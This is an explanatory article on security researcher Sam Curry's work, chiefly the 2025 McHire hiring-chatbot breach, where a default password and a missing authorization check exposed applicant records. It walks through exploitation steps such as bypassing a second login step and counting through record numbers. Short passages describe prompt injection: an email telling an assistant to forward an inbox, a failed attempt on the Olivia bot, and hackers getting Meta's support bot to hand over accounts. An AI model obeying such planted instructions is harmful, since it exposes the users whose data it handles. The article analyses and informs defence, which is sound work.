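# Sam Curry on the security of AI products: the McHire case

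## Sam Curry's earlier work and the web flaws he looks for

Sam Curry is an American security researcher who looks for flaws in websites and apps, reports them to the companies that run them, and publishes how he got in. In June 2025, he and fellow researcher Ian Carroll found that McHire, the chatbot hiring site through which most McDonald's franchisees take job applications, exposed applicants' chats and contact details. Carroll's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025) is the pair's account of the case. Other people soon cited the case in arguments about how fast companies should adopt AI. By then, Curry and Carroll had spent years finding similar flaws in products without AI.

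Curry's blog begins in 2017 with posts about several flaws in Yahoo's services. In 2020 he described gaining access to nearly 100 million Starbucks customer records, and spending three months with four other researchers on Apple's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Later posts deal mainly with cars, but also with Chess.com and the company behind many airline and hotel loyalty programs. Carroll founded Seats.aero, a site for finding flights with points and miles, and does security research outside work. One of his posts describes getting past airport security through SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field.

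A different Sam Curry is chief information security officer at the security company Zscaler and often comments on AI.

### The two checks, and what happens without them

Nearly all the flaws Curry finds are failures of one of two checks that a website should make. Authentication is checking who a user is, for example by a password. Authorization is checking whether that user may see or change a particular record, and a site can fail to do this even if it authenticates every user correctly.

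The simplest authorization failure is called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the page for her order, number 50318, and notices that the number is part of the page's address. She changes it to 50317 and sees a stranger's name, street and purchases. Authentication worked, because she had logged in properly, but the shop's server never checked whether order 50317 belonged to her.

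In *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre called these flaws common and hard to prevent outside the development process. Every application has its own rules about who may see what, so a developer cannot fix the problem by adding a ready-made library. An attacker can also exploit the flaws at scale, for example with a short script that counts through order numbers and collects every order. The agencies cite, among other examples, a 2019 breach at a US financial company that exposed more than 800 million files, including bank statements and mortgage documents.

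CISA recommends replacing sequential record numbers with long random identifiers. The usual kind has 122 random bits, which gives about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so nobody is going to find a stranger's order by counting. Prynn (2021), in *Toxic Tokens*, written for the security firm NCC Group, accepts that this makes an IDOR much harder to exploit, but still calls it dangerous to use such identifiers in place of authorization. The server will still give the record to anyone who presents the right identifier, and identifiers can leak through forwarded links, browser histories, logs and sometimes other parts of the same site. The actual repair is the agencies' other recommendation, to check authorization on every request that reads, changes or deletes sensitive data.

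Default credentials are a preset or easily guessed username and password that still work. A staff interface is the part of a web system that employees or business customers use. It has wider access than the public part because a support agent, for example, has to be able to look up any customer who calls. Single sign-on (SSO) is one central login for many of an organization's applications. It lets a company enforce good passwords in one place, but a flaw in the login system can give an attacker access to all of those applications.

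Prompt injection is the only one of these flaws unique to AI products. An attacker writes text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, an attacker could send an email instructing the assistant that summarizes it to forward the rest of the inbox. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt and rely on a boundary between the two that current models do not enforce. A developer can fix an IDOR by adding the missing check, but it is much less clear where to add a check inside a model that does not keep instructions and data apart.

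### Carmakers and their staff systems

Curry's best-known work before McHire was on the security of car companies' systems. In 2022, he and his friends were examining a scooter company's app on the University of Maryland campus when every scooter in sight began honking and continued for 15 minutes. They wondered what else they could make honk. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* (2023) reports what seven researchers, including Carroll, found over the following months in the systems of more than a dozen car brands and their suppliers.

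Some of Curry's earlier work involved textbook IDOR flaws. The flaw at Toyota's finance arm exposed customers' names, phone numbers, email addresses and loan status. The one at Jaguar and Land Rover exposed home addresses and password hashes, the scrambled form in which sites store passwords. The one at Ferrari gave access to all customer records.

The group got far more from the staff systems. BMW's single sign-on for employees and contractors had a search function that returned the identifier of any account, and a second function that took an identifier and returned the one-time code meant only for the account's owner. With that code, the group could reset the password and take over the account of any employee or contractor. They demonstrated this by opening the portal that BMW's dealers use. Random identifiers would not have prevented the attack, because the search function returned them.

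The group found no flaws in Mercedes-Benz's sign-on page, but got in through a company site where outside repair shops could register. New accounts there appeared to be stored in the same directory as employees' accounts, so anyone could register and reach internal source code and the company chat. The security team at first misunderstood how serious this was and asked for a further demonstration, so the group logged in to many more internal applications.

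### Subaru

*Hacking Subaru* (2025) shows how Curry works from start to finish. He had bought his mother a 2023 Impreza on the condition that he could borrow it and try to hack it. At home around Thanksgiving in 2024, he asked for her login and started with the customer app. He intercepted the messages it sent when it unlocked the car and tried to get the server to accept such a command without permission, but failed. "The authorization worked really well," he writes, and he found little else in the app worth testing.

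So he changed targets. From earlier work on car companies he knew that they often leave employee applications reachable from the open internet, with broader permissions than anything a customer gets. He asked a friend, the researcher Shubham Shah, to help look. Shah noticed that the app's web address led to a second Subaru domain, and a scan of that domain turned up a login page with the title "STARLINK Admin Portal". (STARLINK is Subaru's name for the connected service in its cars and has nothing to do with the satellites.)

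Neither of them had an account, but they could see how the portal handled forgotten passwords by reading its code, which anyone's browser could download. Normally a site emails the account's owner a one-time link or code, called a confirmation token, and accepts a new password only from someone who has it. Subaru's portal accepted a new password for any employee's email address without a token. Another function returned different responses for real and invented addresses, so the two could test their guesses at employees' emails, and their fourth guess was right.

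After they reset that employee's password and logged in, the portal showed a prompt for a second login step, usually a code from a phone. The prompt was just a layer that the browser drew over the page. When they removed it, the buttons underneath worked, because the server sent data without checking whether the user had completed the step.

They now had access to an admin panel that covered customers in the United States, Canada and Japan. Someone who knew a customer's last name and ZIP code, or just a license plate, could look up the car, start or stop it, lock or unlock it, and read the owner's address, emergency contacts and partial billing details. Curry entered his mother's name and found about 1,600 locations from a year of her movements, accurate to within five meters and recorded each time she started the engine. He had not known that Subaru collected this. The two then asked a friend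 whether they could hack her car. They added themselves as authorized users and unlocked it while she watched, and she received no alert. Curry tried only a few cars, all with some connection to him. He inferred from what the panel offered that it reached practically every connected Subaru in the three countries, and he found nothing to suggest otherwise.

Curry sent his report just before midnight on November 20, and by 4 p.m. the next day the attack no longer worked. He says nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously but doesn't explain how he or Subaru knew. He published his account on January 23, 2025.

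At the end of the post, Curry writes that he found it hard to do another piece on car hacking because most of his readers work in security and would already know about password reset flaws and ways to bypass a second login step. He thought the impact and the workings of connected-car systems were worth describing. An 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing information of a car in California without setting off an alarm, because that is a normal part of the job. The system relies on trust, and Curry doubts that anyone can really secure it when "such broad access is built into the system by default."

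That complaint is different from the one about the password reset, which Subaru fixed in less than a day. The fix did not settle how much an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, should be able to see.

### Two more cases from June 2025

In June 2025 Curry, Carroll and Gal Nagli reported a flaw in the portal where the FIA, the world governing body of motorsport, grades racing drivers. *Hacking Formula 1* (2025), by Carroll, explains that anyone could register there and that users could change their own role when they edited their profile. The three made themselves administrators, which gave them access to drivers' passports, CVs and password hashes. The FIA took the site offline the same day and later confirmed the access, according to Autosport's *Hackers gained access to FIA data, including Verstappen's passport*.

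That same month Curry and Shah got into the back office of ClubWPT Gold, an online poker site. In *Hacking the World Poker Tour* (2025), Curry describes a staff account with the password "123456" on a test copy of the system. The same password worked on the live system, where the second login step did not protect accounts because the server let anyone, logged in or not, replace the secret used to generate a user's codes. Curry and Shah stopped when they saw real customers' data. They had to go through one of the site's celebrity ambassadors to find someone who would take them seriously, and the company then fixed everything within hours.

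In the Subaru, FIA and poker cases, the researchers gained access to a staff interface, and the harm they could have done depended mostly on what that interface allowed its ordinary users to do. The technical faults were also similar. Each time, the server acted on a claim from the browser without verifying it, such as that this person may set an employee's password or that this user is an administrator. Under CISA's broad definition, the Subaru reset and the poker site's second login step are arguably IDORs too, since in both a request named somebody else's account and the server changed that account.

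It is harder to say how typical such sites are, because Curry mostly writes about the ones he got into. The Subaru app is a rare exception. A better guide is the list of web application risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) compiles from test data. CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025* reports that broken access control, the category that includes IDOR, again ranked first but turned up in only 3.73% of the applications tested.

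The systems in these cases were ordinary web applications with login pages, profile forms and databases, and none of the cases concerned AI. Curry's blog has no entry about an AI product from 2017 through its October 2025 post about the poker site. The McHire write-up appeared on Carroll's site.

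## The hands-on test of McHire and what Curry and Carroll said about it

Paradox.ai, a software company, built and ran McHire and its chatbot, Olivia, which collects applicants' details and guides them through the application. Curry and Carroll took an interest after seeing complaints on Reddit that Olivia was giving nonsensical answers. Carroll writes as "we" and lists Curry as a collaborator, but doesn't say which of them did what.

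### From the applicant's side to the staff's

Curry and Carroll began by applying for a job at their local McDonald's. Olivia asked for an email address, a phone number and the shifts they could work, then sent them to a personality test powered by Traitify.com. The test had them mark phrases such as "enjoys overtime" as "Me" or "Not Me". Carroll found this disturbing and easy to game, since an applicant only has to accept whatever an employer would like and reject anything that sounds argumentative. After the test, the application stalled, apparently pending human review.

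The two then tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed. The bot seemed to be "locked to a list of pre-set responses or something similar," Carroll writes. The applicants' part of the site also had no interesting APIs (server functions that a web page calls to fetch or change data). So they turned to the staff interface, as Curry had done at Subaru.

Restaurant owners log in to McHire on a separate page. It directed them to McDonald's single sign-on but also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". Curry and Carroll followed that link, entered 123456 as both username and password, and got in.

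They were now administrators of a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox.ai. They could see how the software worked, but they hadn't yet reached anyone's data. To see more, they applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and watched from the employer's side. A restaurant can follow applicants' conversations with Olivia as they happen and step in at certain points, such as after an applicant finishes the personality test.

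While looking at their own conversation, Curry and Carroll noticed the request that fetched the candidate's information. It identified the candidate by a number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. They lowered the number and got the details of a real McDonald's applicant.

The server returned the applicant's name, email address, phone number and address, the stage the application had reached, and everything the applicant had entered in forms, such as available shifts. It also returned a login token, a string of characters that a site accepts as proof that someone has already logged in. Anyone with the token could enter the applicants' side of McHire as that person. Carroll writes that this would reveal the raw chat messages and "presumably other information", which suggests that he and Curry didn't look. In Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, Gal Diskin of the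 security company Delinea points out that an attacker could have used the tokens to impersonate applicants.

Carroll's write-up describes all this as a cursory review that took a few hours. He gave a shorter time to WIRED, which first reported the story. Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details* quotes him as saying that he started applying for a job and 30 minutes later had "full access to virtually every application" ever made to McDonald's. Both could be true if he and Curry got in within half an hour and spent the rest working out what they had found, but he doesn't explain the difference.

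### What the password did and what the missing check did

The weak password opened only a test restaurant, and the real applicants' records came from the second flaw, an IDOR. News coverage tended to conflate the two flaws. Krebs on Security (2025), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the password exposed 64 million records. The article in Communications of the ACM opens with the question of what kind of system lets someone enter 123456 twice and get 64 million records in return.

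When Curry and Carroll requested a stranger's record, the server identified the account making the request but didn't check whether that account was allowed to see the record. Carroll writes that anyone "with a McHire account and access to any inbox" could have done the same. If so, the manager of one restaurant could have read the details of people who had applied to any other.

If Paradox.ai had fixed only the password, strangers would have lost their easy way in, but any restaurant's account, or any account with a stolen password, would still have given access to the whole collection. If the company had added only the authorization check, a stranger could still have logged in with 123456, but would have found only a test restaurant and a list of Paradox.ai employees.

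On Hacker News, a technology forum where Curry posted a link to the write-up, one commenter disputed this reading. The commenter argued that the real flaw was the login, because the record numbers would have been irrelevant with a second login step or without the default password. Another replied that the hole would still have been there but might have gone unnoticed. The first commenter had assumed that the test account was meant to see everything, and agreed that if it wasn't, the flaw was an IDOR.

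Paradox.ai's report on the incident, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), supports Carroll. The company describes a vulnerability in the API, separate from the password, and says it patched the API as well as revoking the account's credentials. There would have been little to patch if the account had simply been using broad permissions it was meant to have. That assumption is understandable, though, because Curry and Carroll had come in through a link for the vendor's staff, and Carroll doesn't report trying an ordinary restaurant's account.

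The article in Communications of the ACM notes that with single sign-on, only McDonald's staff could have reached the data. That would have been a big improvement, but it would still have given access to a very large number of people who had no reason to see the data.

### Where the 64 million comes from

Nobody outside Paradox.ai has counted the exposed records. The figure of 64 million comes from the number on Curry and Carroll's own test application. They tried a few lower numbers, found other people's data, and inferred that the remaining numbers would also lead to applicants' data. Carroll's title refers to 64 million job applications, while his text refers to more than 64 million applicants, which is a stronger claim.

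Paradox.ai says the researchers retrieved seven records. Five belonged to candidates in the United States and included names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The other two contained no personal information. The company adds that most of the chat records in the system were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. It also says the records were chats and "NOT job applications".

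If most of the records were empty in this sense, fewer than 32 million identified anyone. Five out of seven would suggest about 46 million, but seven records are too few to settle the matter. Even if only half of all the records contained personal information, a random seven would include five or more such records about 23% of the time. These seven also weren't chosen at random, since Carroll describes counting down from the newest number, so they were probably recent. Paradox.ai could count its own records, but its statement gives no figure beyond "the majority".

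Many of the 64 million applications may have come from the same people. One Hacker News commenter divided 64 million by the 13,647 McDonald's restaurants in the United States, got nearly 4,700 applications for each, and thought that was too many. Another replied that turnover is high, that McDonald's also operates in other countries, and that the same people apply to every restaurant in their area. The test account dates from 2019 or earlier, and over six years the first commenter's figure comes to about 15 applications per restaurant per week, which seems plausible for fast food. It seems much less plausible that 64 million different people applied, since that would be almost a fifth of the US population.

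I would give less weight to the distinction between chats and applications.

People apply on McHire through the chat, and the data Carroll lists includes what they entered in forms and how far they had got. The distinction between a chat and an application matters if many people opened a chat and left before giving a name, which might explain the empty records.

The accounts also differ on addresses. Carroll's list just has "address", which Computing takes to mean a physical address. Paradox.ai mentions only IP addresses, and Diskin lists both IP and home addresses. The difference matters to applicants because a stranger could use a home address to find them.

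### What the two said about the harm

Curry commented briefly on the case to WIRED. He saw a large risk of phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender to get information or money, because the applicants were waiting to hear back about a job. He also thought the data would suit a payroll scam.

Such a scam could work because someone who has just applied to McDonald's expects a message from a recruiter they have never met, and a new employee expects to be asked for bank details. A fraudster could have used the stage of each application to see who was still waiting, and the list of shifts to make a fake job offer more convincing. Paradox.ai stressed that no Social Security numbers were exposed, but a fraudster could have persuaded victims to supply them. Curry was describing what a thief could have done, and Carroll's write-up doesn't report that anyone did it.

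Carroll told WIRED that he wanted to investigate because he found using a chatbot to screen new hires "uniquely dystopian". That view is about how companies should treat job applicants, and he formed it before he knew of any security flaw.

The phrase "simple web-based vulnerabilities" is WIRED's, not Curry's or Carroll's. In his write-up, Carroll calls the flaws "two serious issues". The two researchers don't compare ordinary web flaws with attacks on AI models, either in the write-up or in their remarks to WIRED.

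Curry appears to have published nothing else about McHire. He didn't comment in the Hacker News thread he started, and Communications of the ACM reported that neither he nor Carroll was available for comment.

Curry's earlier interviews don't offer a clear view on AI security either. After his work on Kia's cars, he talked to the security company ReversingLabs, which summarized his broader point as that many organizations still rely on outdated security practices. McHire would fit that description, but he wasn't talking about AI. Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *Episode 65* (2024) is a two-and-a-half-hour interview whose description covers ethics, motivation and several of his hacks, but doesn't mention AI. The most relevant interview is an episode of *CROC Talks* that the security company Wiz advertises as covering "AI's impact on security", but the description doesn't say what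 Curry thinks that impact is.

### Do ordinary flaws matter more than attacks on the model?

McHire is a poor case for comparing prompt injection with other kinds of attack. The researchers succeeded through a bad password and a missing check. They got nowhere with prompt injection, but it hardly had a target.

HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* credits Paradox.ai with having "seemingly done a good job" of protecting the chatbot against prompt injection. Carroll's more modest explanation is that Olivia seemed unable to give any answer that wasn't on a list. A bot like that can pick the wrong answer, which would also fit the complaints on Reddit, but it can't be prompted to write out another applicant's phone number. Restricting a bot this way is a good safety measure, but it doesn't show that Paradox.ai could protect a chatbot that writes its own answers. Carroll also doesn't say what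 the two typed or how many times they tried, and the phrase "or something similar" shows that they were guessing at how Olivia worked.

Models that write their own replies are harder to secure, because they don't reliably keep instructions and data apart. According to *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, the danger comes from combining sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Olivia took in text from strangers and handled personal data, but preset replies would have given it little means of sending that data out. A hiring assistant that read résumés, searched the applicant database and wrote its own emails would combine all three, so the failed attack on Olivia is almost no evidence of how well such a product would resist one.

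In other cases, attackers got in through the chatbot itself. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts*, hackers said they had taken over accounts by asking Meta's support bot to change the email address on them. This also looks a lot like a missing authorization check, since the system changed an account for someone who didn't own it. Chatbot flaws and authorization flaws are harder to tell apart once a chatbot can change records.

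The McHire case can't show how common either kind is. 404 Media also reported that hackers had got into the backend of Chattr, another hiring chatbot, which fast food franchises use, and could seemingly accept or reject applicants. But we can't work out a rate from two break-ins without knowing how many similar products researchers tested and failed to get into. Curry and Carroll also specialize in web flaws, so it's not surprising that they found web flaws.

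The case does support the narrower point that a company could make its chatbot immune to prompt injection and still expose every applicant's details. Olivia's restrictions did not protect the data it had collected, because that data was also available through a staff interface with a missing check.

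## Company statements and stolen-password records on Paradox.ai's security

Curry and Carroll struggled to tell Paradox.ai what they had found because the company had no public contact for reporting flaws. They "had to resort to emailing random people," Carroll writes. He adds that on its security page, the company just told them they didn't have to worry about security. Curry and Shah had a similar problem with the poker site that same month.

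Paradox.ai's page *We worry about security, so you don't have to* takes its title from the slogan at the top. A Hacker News commenter linked to a February 2025 copy of the page under nan60's post *'123456' password exposed chats for 64M McDonald's job applicants*, so the slogan predates the case. Paradox.ai wrote the page for employers, whom it invites to request a demo, and software vendors often promise to handle security for their customers. But a vendor that does so needs to give outsiders a way to report problems.

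Carroll complains about one vendor and makes no general claim about AI hiring tools. He also says Paradox.ai responded promptly and cooperatively once the emails reached the right people. The company fixed the flaws and committed to looking for other vulnerabilities.

### How quickly Paradox.ai fixed the flaws

Carroll's write-up ends with a log of the disclosure, in US Eastern Time:

| Time | Event | Time since the report |
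|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025, 5:46 pm | Curry and Carroll report the flaws to Paradox.ai and McDonald's | – |
| June 30, 6:24 pm | McDonald's confirms receipt and asks for technical details | 38 minutes |
| June 30, 7:31 pm | The password no longer works | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| July 1, 9:44 pm | Curry and Carroll ask about progress | 27 hours 58 minutes |
| July 1, 10:18 pm | Paradox.ai confirms that it has resolved the issues | 28 hours 32 minutes |

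McDonald's told WIRED that Paradox.ai had fixed the problem on the day of the report, according to heise online's *Data leak at McDonald's and the AI company Paradox commissioned for recruitment*. Paradox.ai says the fix took a few hours. The log supports both companies' accounts of the password fix. For the missing authorization check, it shows only when Paradox.ai confirmed the fix, 34 minutes after the researchers asked. The company may have fixed it on the first evening without telling the researchers, or on July 1.

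The difference matters a little because disabling one password did nothing about other McHire accounts. Even if the slower timeline is correct, Paradox.ai took little more than a day.

### What Paradox.ai and McDonald's said

In its *Responsible Security Update*, published on July 9, Paradox.ai wrote, "We take responsibility for this issue. Full stop," and thanked the researchers. Its chief legal officer, Stephanie King, told WIRED, "We own this," as quoted in TechRepublic's *Fast Food, Weak Passwords*.

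According to the post, Paradox.ai had tightened its password rules since creating the test account but never changed that account's password. Nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and the company says it should have shut the account down. Its penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission, had also missed the flaw in the API.

McDonald's told WIRED that it was disappointed by an unacceptable vulnerability at a third-party provider, Paradox.ai, and had asked the provider to fix it immediately, heise online reports. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's also said that it was committed to holding vendors to high data protection standards and that the effect was limited because the researchers had viewed only five records.

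Paradox.ai says it is confident, based on its records, that no third party except the researchers entered the test account. That is better evidence than outsiders have, but it covers only one account, and Carroll thought that anyone with a McHire account could have exploited the missing check. To rule out earlier misuse, Paradox.ai would have had to search its records for any account that had requested information about other restaurants' applicants. *Responsible Security Update* makes the broader claim that only the researchers viewed candidates' information "because of this incident", but doesn't describe such a search.

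The company also promised a bug bounty program and an easy way to contact its security team. It has kept the second promise: by August 2026, its security page listed an email address for the team. It may not have started the bounty program. Communications of the ACM reported later in 2025 that Paradox.ai had not announced one, and the 2026 security page doesn't mention one. The company could be running a private program for invited researchers, but that would do little for outsiders who come across a flaw, as Curry and Carroll did.

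### Passwords stolen from employees' devices

On July 17, 2025, Krebs on Security reported that malware had infected the devices of two Paradox.ai employees in Vietnam. Brian Krebs found this by looking through stolen passwords that breach-tracking services had collected, not by testing the company's systems.

The malware was an infostealer, which copies a device's saved passwords and its login cookies, which store login tokens like the ones McHire exposed. One infection, at the end of June 2025, was on the device of a developer with administrator access. It exposed hundreds of passwords, most of them weak and many only slightly different from one another. The other, at the end of 2024, exposed an employee's login for GitHub, where programmers store code. Browser records suggest that both employees had repeatedly downloaded pirated films and shows, a common source of such malware, though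 Krebs couldn't establish how the developer's device became infected.

The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large customers, including Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi. The reuse was a bigger problem than the password's length, since a thief who obtained one customer's password would have had the others' too. Krebs points out that password-cracking systems can work out a seven-digit number almost instantly, as there are only ten million possibilities, but that hardly mattered here because the malware took the passwords themselves, whatever their length.

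Paradox.ai confirmed the theft from the developer's device, which it said was his personal one, and said it learned of the theft shortly afterwards. It said that few of the passwords still worked, and that most were on the device only because he had moved the contents of a password manager from an old computer. The company also said it had required single sign-on with a second login step since 2020.

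This answer is reasonable for the customer accounts but weaker for the single sign-on system itself. The stolen data included the developer's login for that system, with a password ending in 202506, which looks like June 2025 and suggests the password was still in use. The data also included a login cookie with a December 2025 expiry date and another for the company's account at Atlassian, a maker of project management software.

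On some systems, a thief who copies a login cookie can skip both the password and the second login step. These cookies may have stopped working before December, though. One of Krebs's readers noted that a server can reject a cookie long before its expiry date, for example if it arrives from an unexpected location or an administrator has cancelled it. Krebs also found signs that someone had recently offered to sell remote access to the developer's device. The article includes no reply from Paradox.ai on that point or on the second employee's device.

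None of this shows that anyone stole McHire data. Krebs doesn't report that anyone used the stolen passwords to enter a Paradox.ai system, and McDonald's isn't among the customers he names. But his findings make it harder to treat the McHire password as an isolated leftover from 2019. Paradox.ai said the McHire incident affected no other client, which may well be true, but the developer's habits had put other clients' accounts at risk too.

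### What the security audits checked

In February 2019, Paradox (2019) announced that it had completed audits for two well-known security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. The company promised clients "peace of mind" in the release, and it still displays both standards on its security page.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks whether the company identifies its risks, assigns responsibility for them and follows its own procedures. SOC 2 Type II is an independent auditor's report on whether a company's safeguards were well designed and worked over a period of time. Paradox.ai's report covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

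If a company has a rule that it closes unused accounts, an auditor would normally ask for the rule and for evidence that staff had followed it in a sample of cases. The auditor won't find a forgotten test account if it isn't on the list used to draw the sample. Auditors also don't normally log in and change record numbers to see what comes back. Penetration tests are meant to check for that, but Paradox.ai's tests missed the flaw.

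Krebs asked how Paradox.ai could have passed such audits with these practices. The company replied that in 2019 it had not held contractors to its internal standards, but that it had since changed this and updated its password requirements several times. This may explain some of the weak passwords, but not the test account, unless a contractor set that up. The reply is also awkward for the company because a customer reading about the audits in 2019 would hardly have guessed that contractors worked to a lower standard.

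It is hard to blame the 2019 auditors for the test account. Communications of the ACM reports that Paradox.ai set it up that year, which could have been after the February announcement. The more important question is why no later review caught the account, which sat unused for about six years. Ermis Catevatis, who heads cloud security at Hiring Branch, another maker of AI hiring tools, told the magazine that both standards describe the kinds of controls missing at McHire, including a second login step and regular reviews to disable dormant accounts with high privileges. Meeting the standards on paper didn't ensure that Paradox.ai had applied these controls to every account.

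### Who answers for the flaw

Paradox.ai had the most direct responsibility because it built and ran the software and left the test account open. In the 2019 announcement, its chief operating officer, Marc Chesley, had told customers that companies storing data in the cloud remain responsible for the security of their applications.

It is less clear how much responsibility McDonald's shared. Experts who spoke to Communications of the ACM thought an employer has duties of its own. Adam Pilton of Heimdal Security said customer and vendor are both typically responsible for default passwords, and failures often occur when each assumes the other will deal with them. Temi Adebambo, who heads security at Microsoft Gaming, said this happens when a contractor sets up a system with a default password and expects the customer to change it at the handover, but the customer doesn't.

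McHire doesn't fit that common problem well. The test account belonged to Paradox.ai, and there is no sign that McDonald's knew about it or could have changed its password.

Tony Smales of the consultancy ThinOps divided the blame between Paradox.ai and McDonald's, which fits the facts better. He thought Paradox.ai had the first duty of care once the system held real applicants' data, and that its process for managing accounts had failed. But he also thought McDonald's should have demanded proof, before McHire went live, that no default passwords remained.

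McDonald's could have checked more than that. The link for "Paradox team members" was visible, so anyone at McDonald's could have asked who used it to get around the single sign-on. A tester with accounts at two restaurants could have tried to open one restaurant's applicant records from the other's account, which is a standard way to look for an IDOR. McDonald's may have run such checks and missed the flaws, as Paradox.ai's testers did. It hasn't said whether it ran them, and it didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

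In a Polish case unrelated to McHire or Paradox.ai, the data protection authority, UODO, held both McDonald's and a supplier responsible for a leak of restaurant workers' data. McDonald's Polska had handed the scheduling system to a public relations contractor, 24/7 Communication, which misconfigured a server and exposed workers' names, working hours and national identification or passport numbers. UODO's *Both controller and processor are responsible for the protection of personal data* (2025) describes the case.

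The regulator held McDonald's Polska responsible even though the company could not configure the system itself. It found that the company had never verified whether the contractor could protect the data, relying only on their earlier work together on public relations. McDonald's Polska had also failed to carry out the audits provided for in the contract, and neither company had analyzed the risks. The contractor hadn't considered the scheduling system its responsibility. The regulator also held McDonald's Polska responsible for the data of franchisees' workers, because it owned the system and had decided what data to collect.

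The fines were about €4.02 million for McDonald's Polska and €43,680 for the contractor, according to EDPB's *Polish SA* (2025), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. Fines under EU data protection law depend partly on a company's size, so the gap isn't a good measure of blame. The decision is dated June 23, 2025, a week before Curry and Carroll reported the McHire flaws. Because it rests on EU law, it doesn't settle what McDonald's owed applicants in the United States. But a European employer that blamed its supplier for a leak like McHire's would probably have to show that it had checked the supplier's security.

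No lawsuit over McHire appears to have become public, and it is unclear whether any regulator has looked into the case.

On August 21, 2025, about seven weeks after the researchers' report, Workday (2025), a large maker of personnel and finance software, announced an agreement to buy Paradox.ai. Workday completed the purchase on October 1 and now sells the chatbot technology alongside its own recruiting software. Workday didn't mention the McHire flaws when it announced the completed purchase that day.

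## Commentary on McHire and comparison with other AI security incidents

Other people soon began to argue about whether McHire was an AI failure at all. Curry and Carroll stayed out of it.

In the Hacker News thread that Curry started, which is copied on frontpage, the commenter bravesoul2 wrote that the case "involves AI but AI wasn't the cause" and blamed the IDOR. Another commenter, TZubiri, held the AI industry more responsible. Executives had vetted and approved the vendor, and TZubiri connected that decision with a wider disregard for safety in AI.

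Both could be right, because bravesoul2 was explaining how the data got out and TZubiri was asking why McDonald's had trusted this supplier. Carroll's write-up supports the first claim, since neither the password nor the missing check involved a language model. Assessing the second would require evidence about how McDonald's chose and reviewed Paradox.ai, which McDonald's hasn't published. TZubiri also wondered whether the vendor had used AI to write its software. AI-written code can't explain the test account, which is older than the AI tools that write whole programs, but it might explain the missing check, because Paradox.ai hasn't said when it wrote that part of the API.

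Security firms mostly described the flaws as bravesoul2 did. Adversa AI's *McDonald's AI Hiring chatbot Olivia by Paradox.ai Security Incident* (2025) blames "the same old web stacks" and rules out an exotic jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). In TechSpective's *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Breach Reveals the Dark Side of Automated Recruitment*, Aditi Gupta of Black Duck, which sells software security testing, listed unchanged default credentials, an old account left open, missing access controls and weak monitoring.

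These firms profit when companies worry about security. Adversa AI sells simulated attacks on AI systems, and its analysis ends by urging readers to budget for a subscription. It also lists a lack of protection against prompt injection among McHire's problems, although Carroll reported that prompt injection failed and Adversa AI itself calls those tests "uneventful". But the firms' basic description doesn't depend on their sales pitch, since Spain's public cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives much the same one in *Security flaw in McDonald's AI recruitment system exposes data of millions*. Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) calls the breach preventable.

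The least accurate reading was Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism, *McDonald's Idiotic AI Hiring System Just Leaked Personal Data*. Wilkins calls Olivia a treasure trove for "a hacker who knows how to crack LLMs" (large language models), but the method that worked, which he describes later in the article, required no knowledge of language models. He also assumes that Olivia was a language model and that its odd answers were hallucinations, while Carroll thought it was choosing from preset responses. Wilkins concludes that McHire was an example of irresponsible LLM adoption, but if Carroll was right, it is a poor example.

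TechRepublic was more careful and wrote that the case raised questions about AI adoption and the oversight of vendors. It named strong authentication, audit logs and proper encryption as basics that companies can't overlook in the race to automate hiring. Encryption would have done little here, because a server decrypts a record for any user it treats as entitled to see it. The list leaves out authorization, which was the larger problem.

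### Two incident databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news of harm from AI. *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data*, the monitor's entry on McHire, classes the case as an AI incident on the grounds that the chatbot was central to collecting and storing the data. The page labels this reasoning as AI-generated and carries a warning not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its members. Citing the entry as an OECD finding that AI had failed would therefore be misleading.

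The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains where such labels come from. A news service groups articles into events and passes on only those tagged with AI-related concepts. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and if the articles' labels differ from the event's, the event gets the most common label among the articles.

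The result depends heavily on how journalists describe an incident, and most headlines about McHire called it an AI hiring tool or bot. If McDonald's had used a plain web form with the same two flaws, the incident would probably never have reached the classifier.

The OECD also defines AI incidents broadly, as events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to actual harm, including violations of human rights. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The word "indirectly" means that a chatbot's role in gathering the data can count, even if the chatbot worked correctly.

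It is harder to say whether McHire caused actual harm. The entry refers to a breach of privacy and to "potential harm to millions". Only two researchers are known to have seen applicants' details, and they opened a handful of records to demonstrate the problem. That is a breach of privacy in a narrow sense, but the possible harm to everyone else seems closer to the OECD's definition of a hazard.

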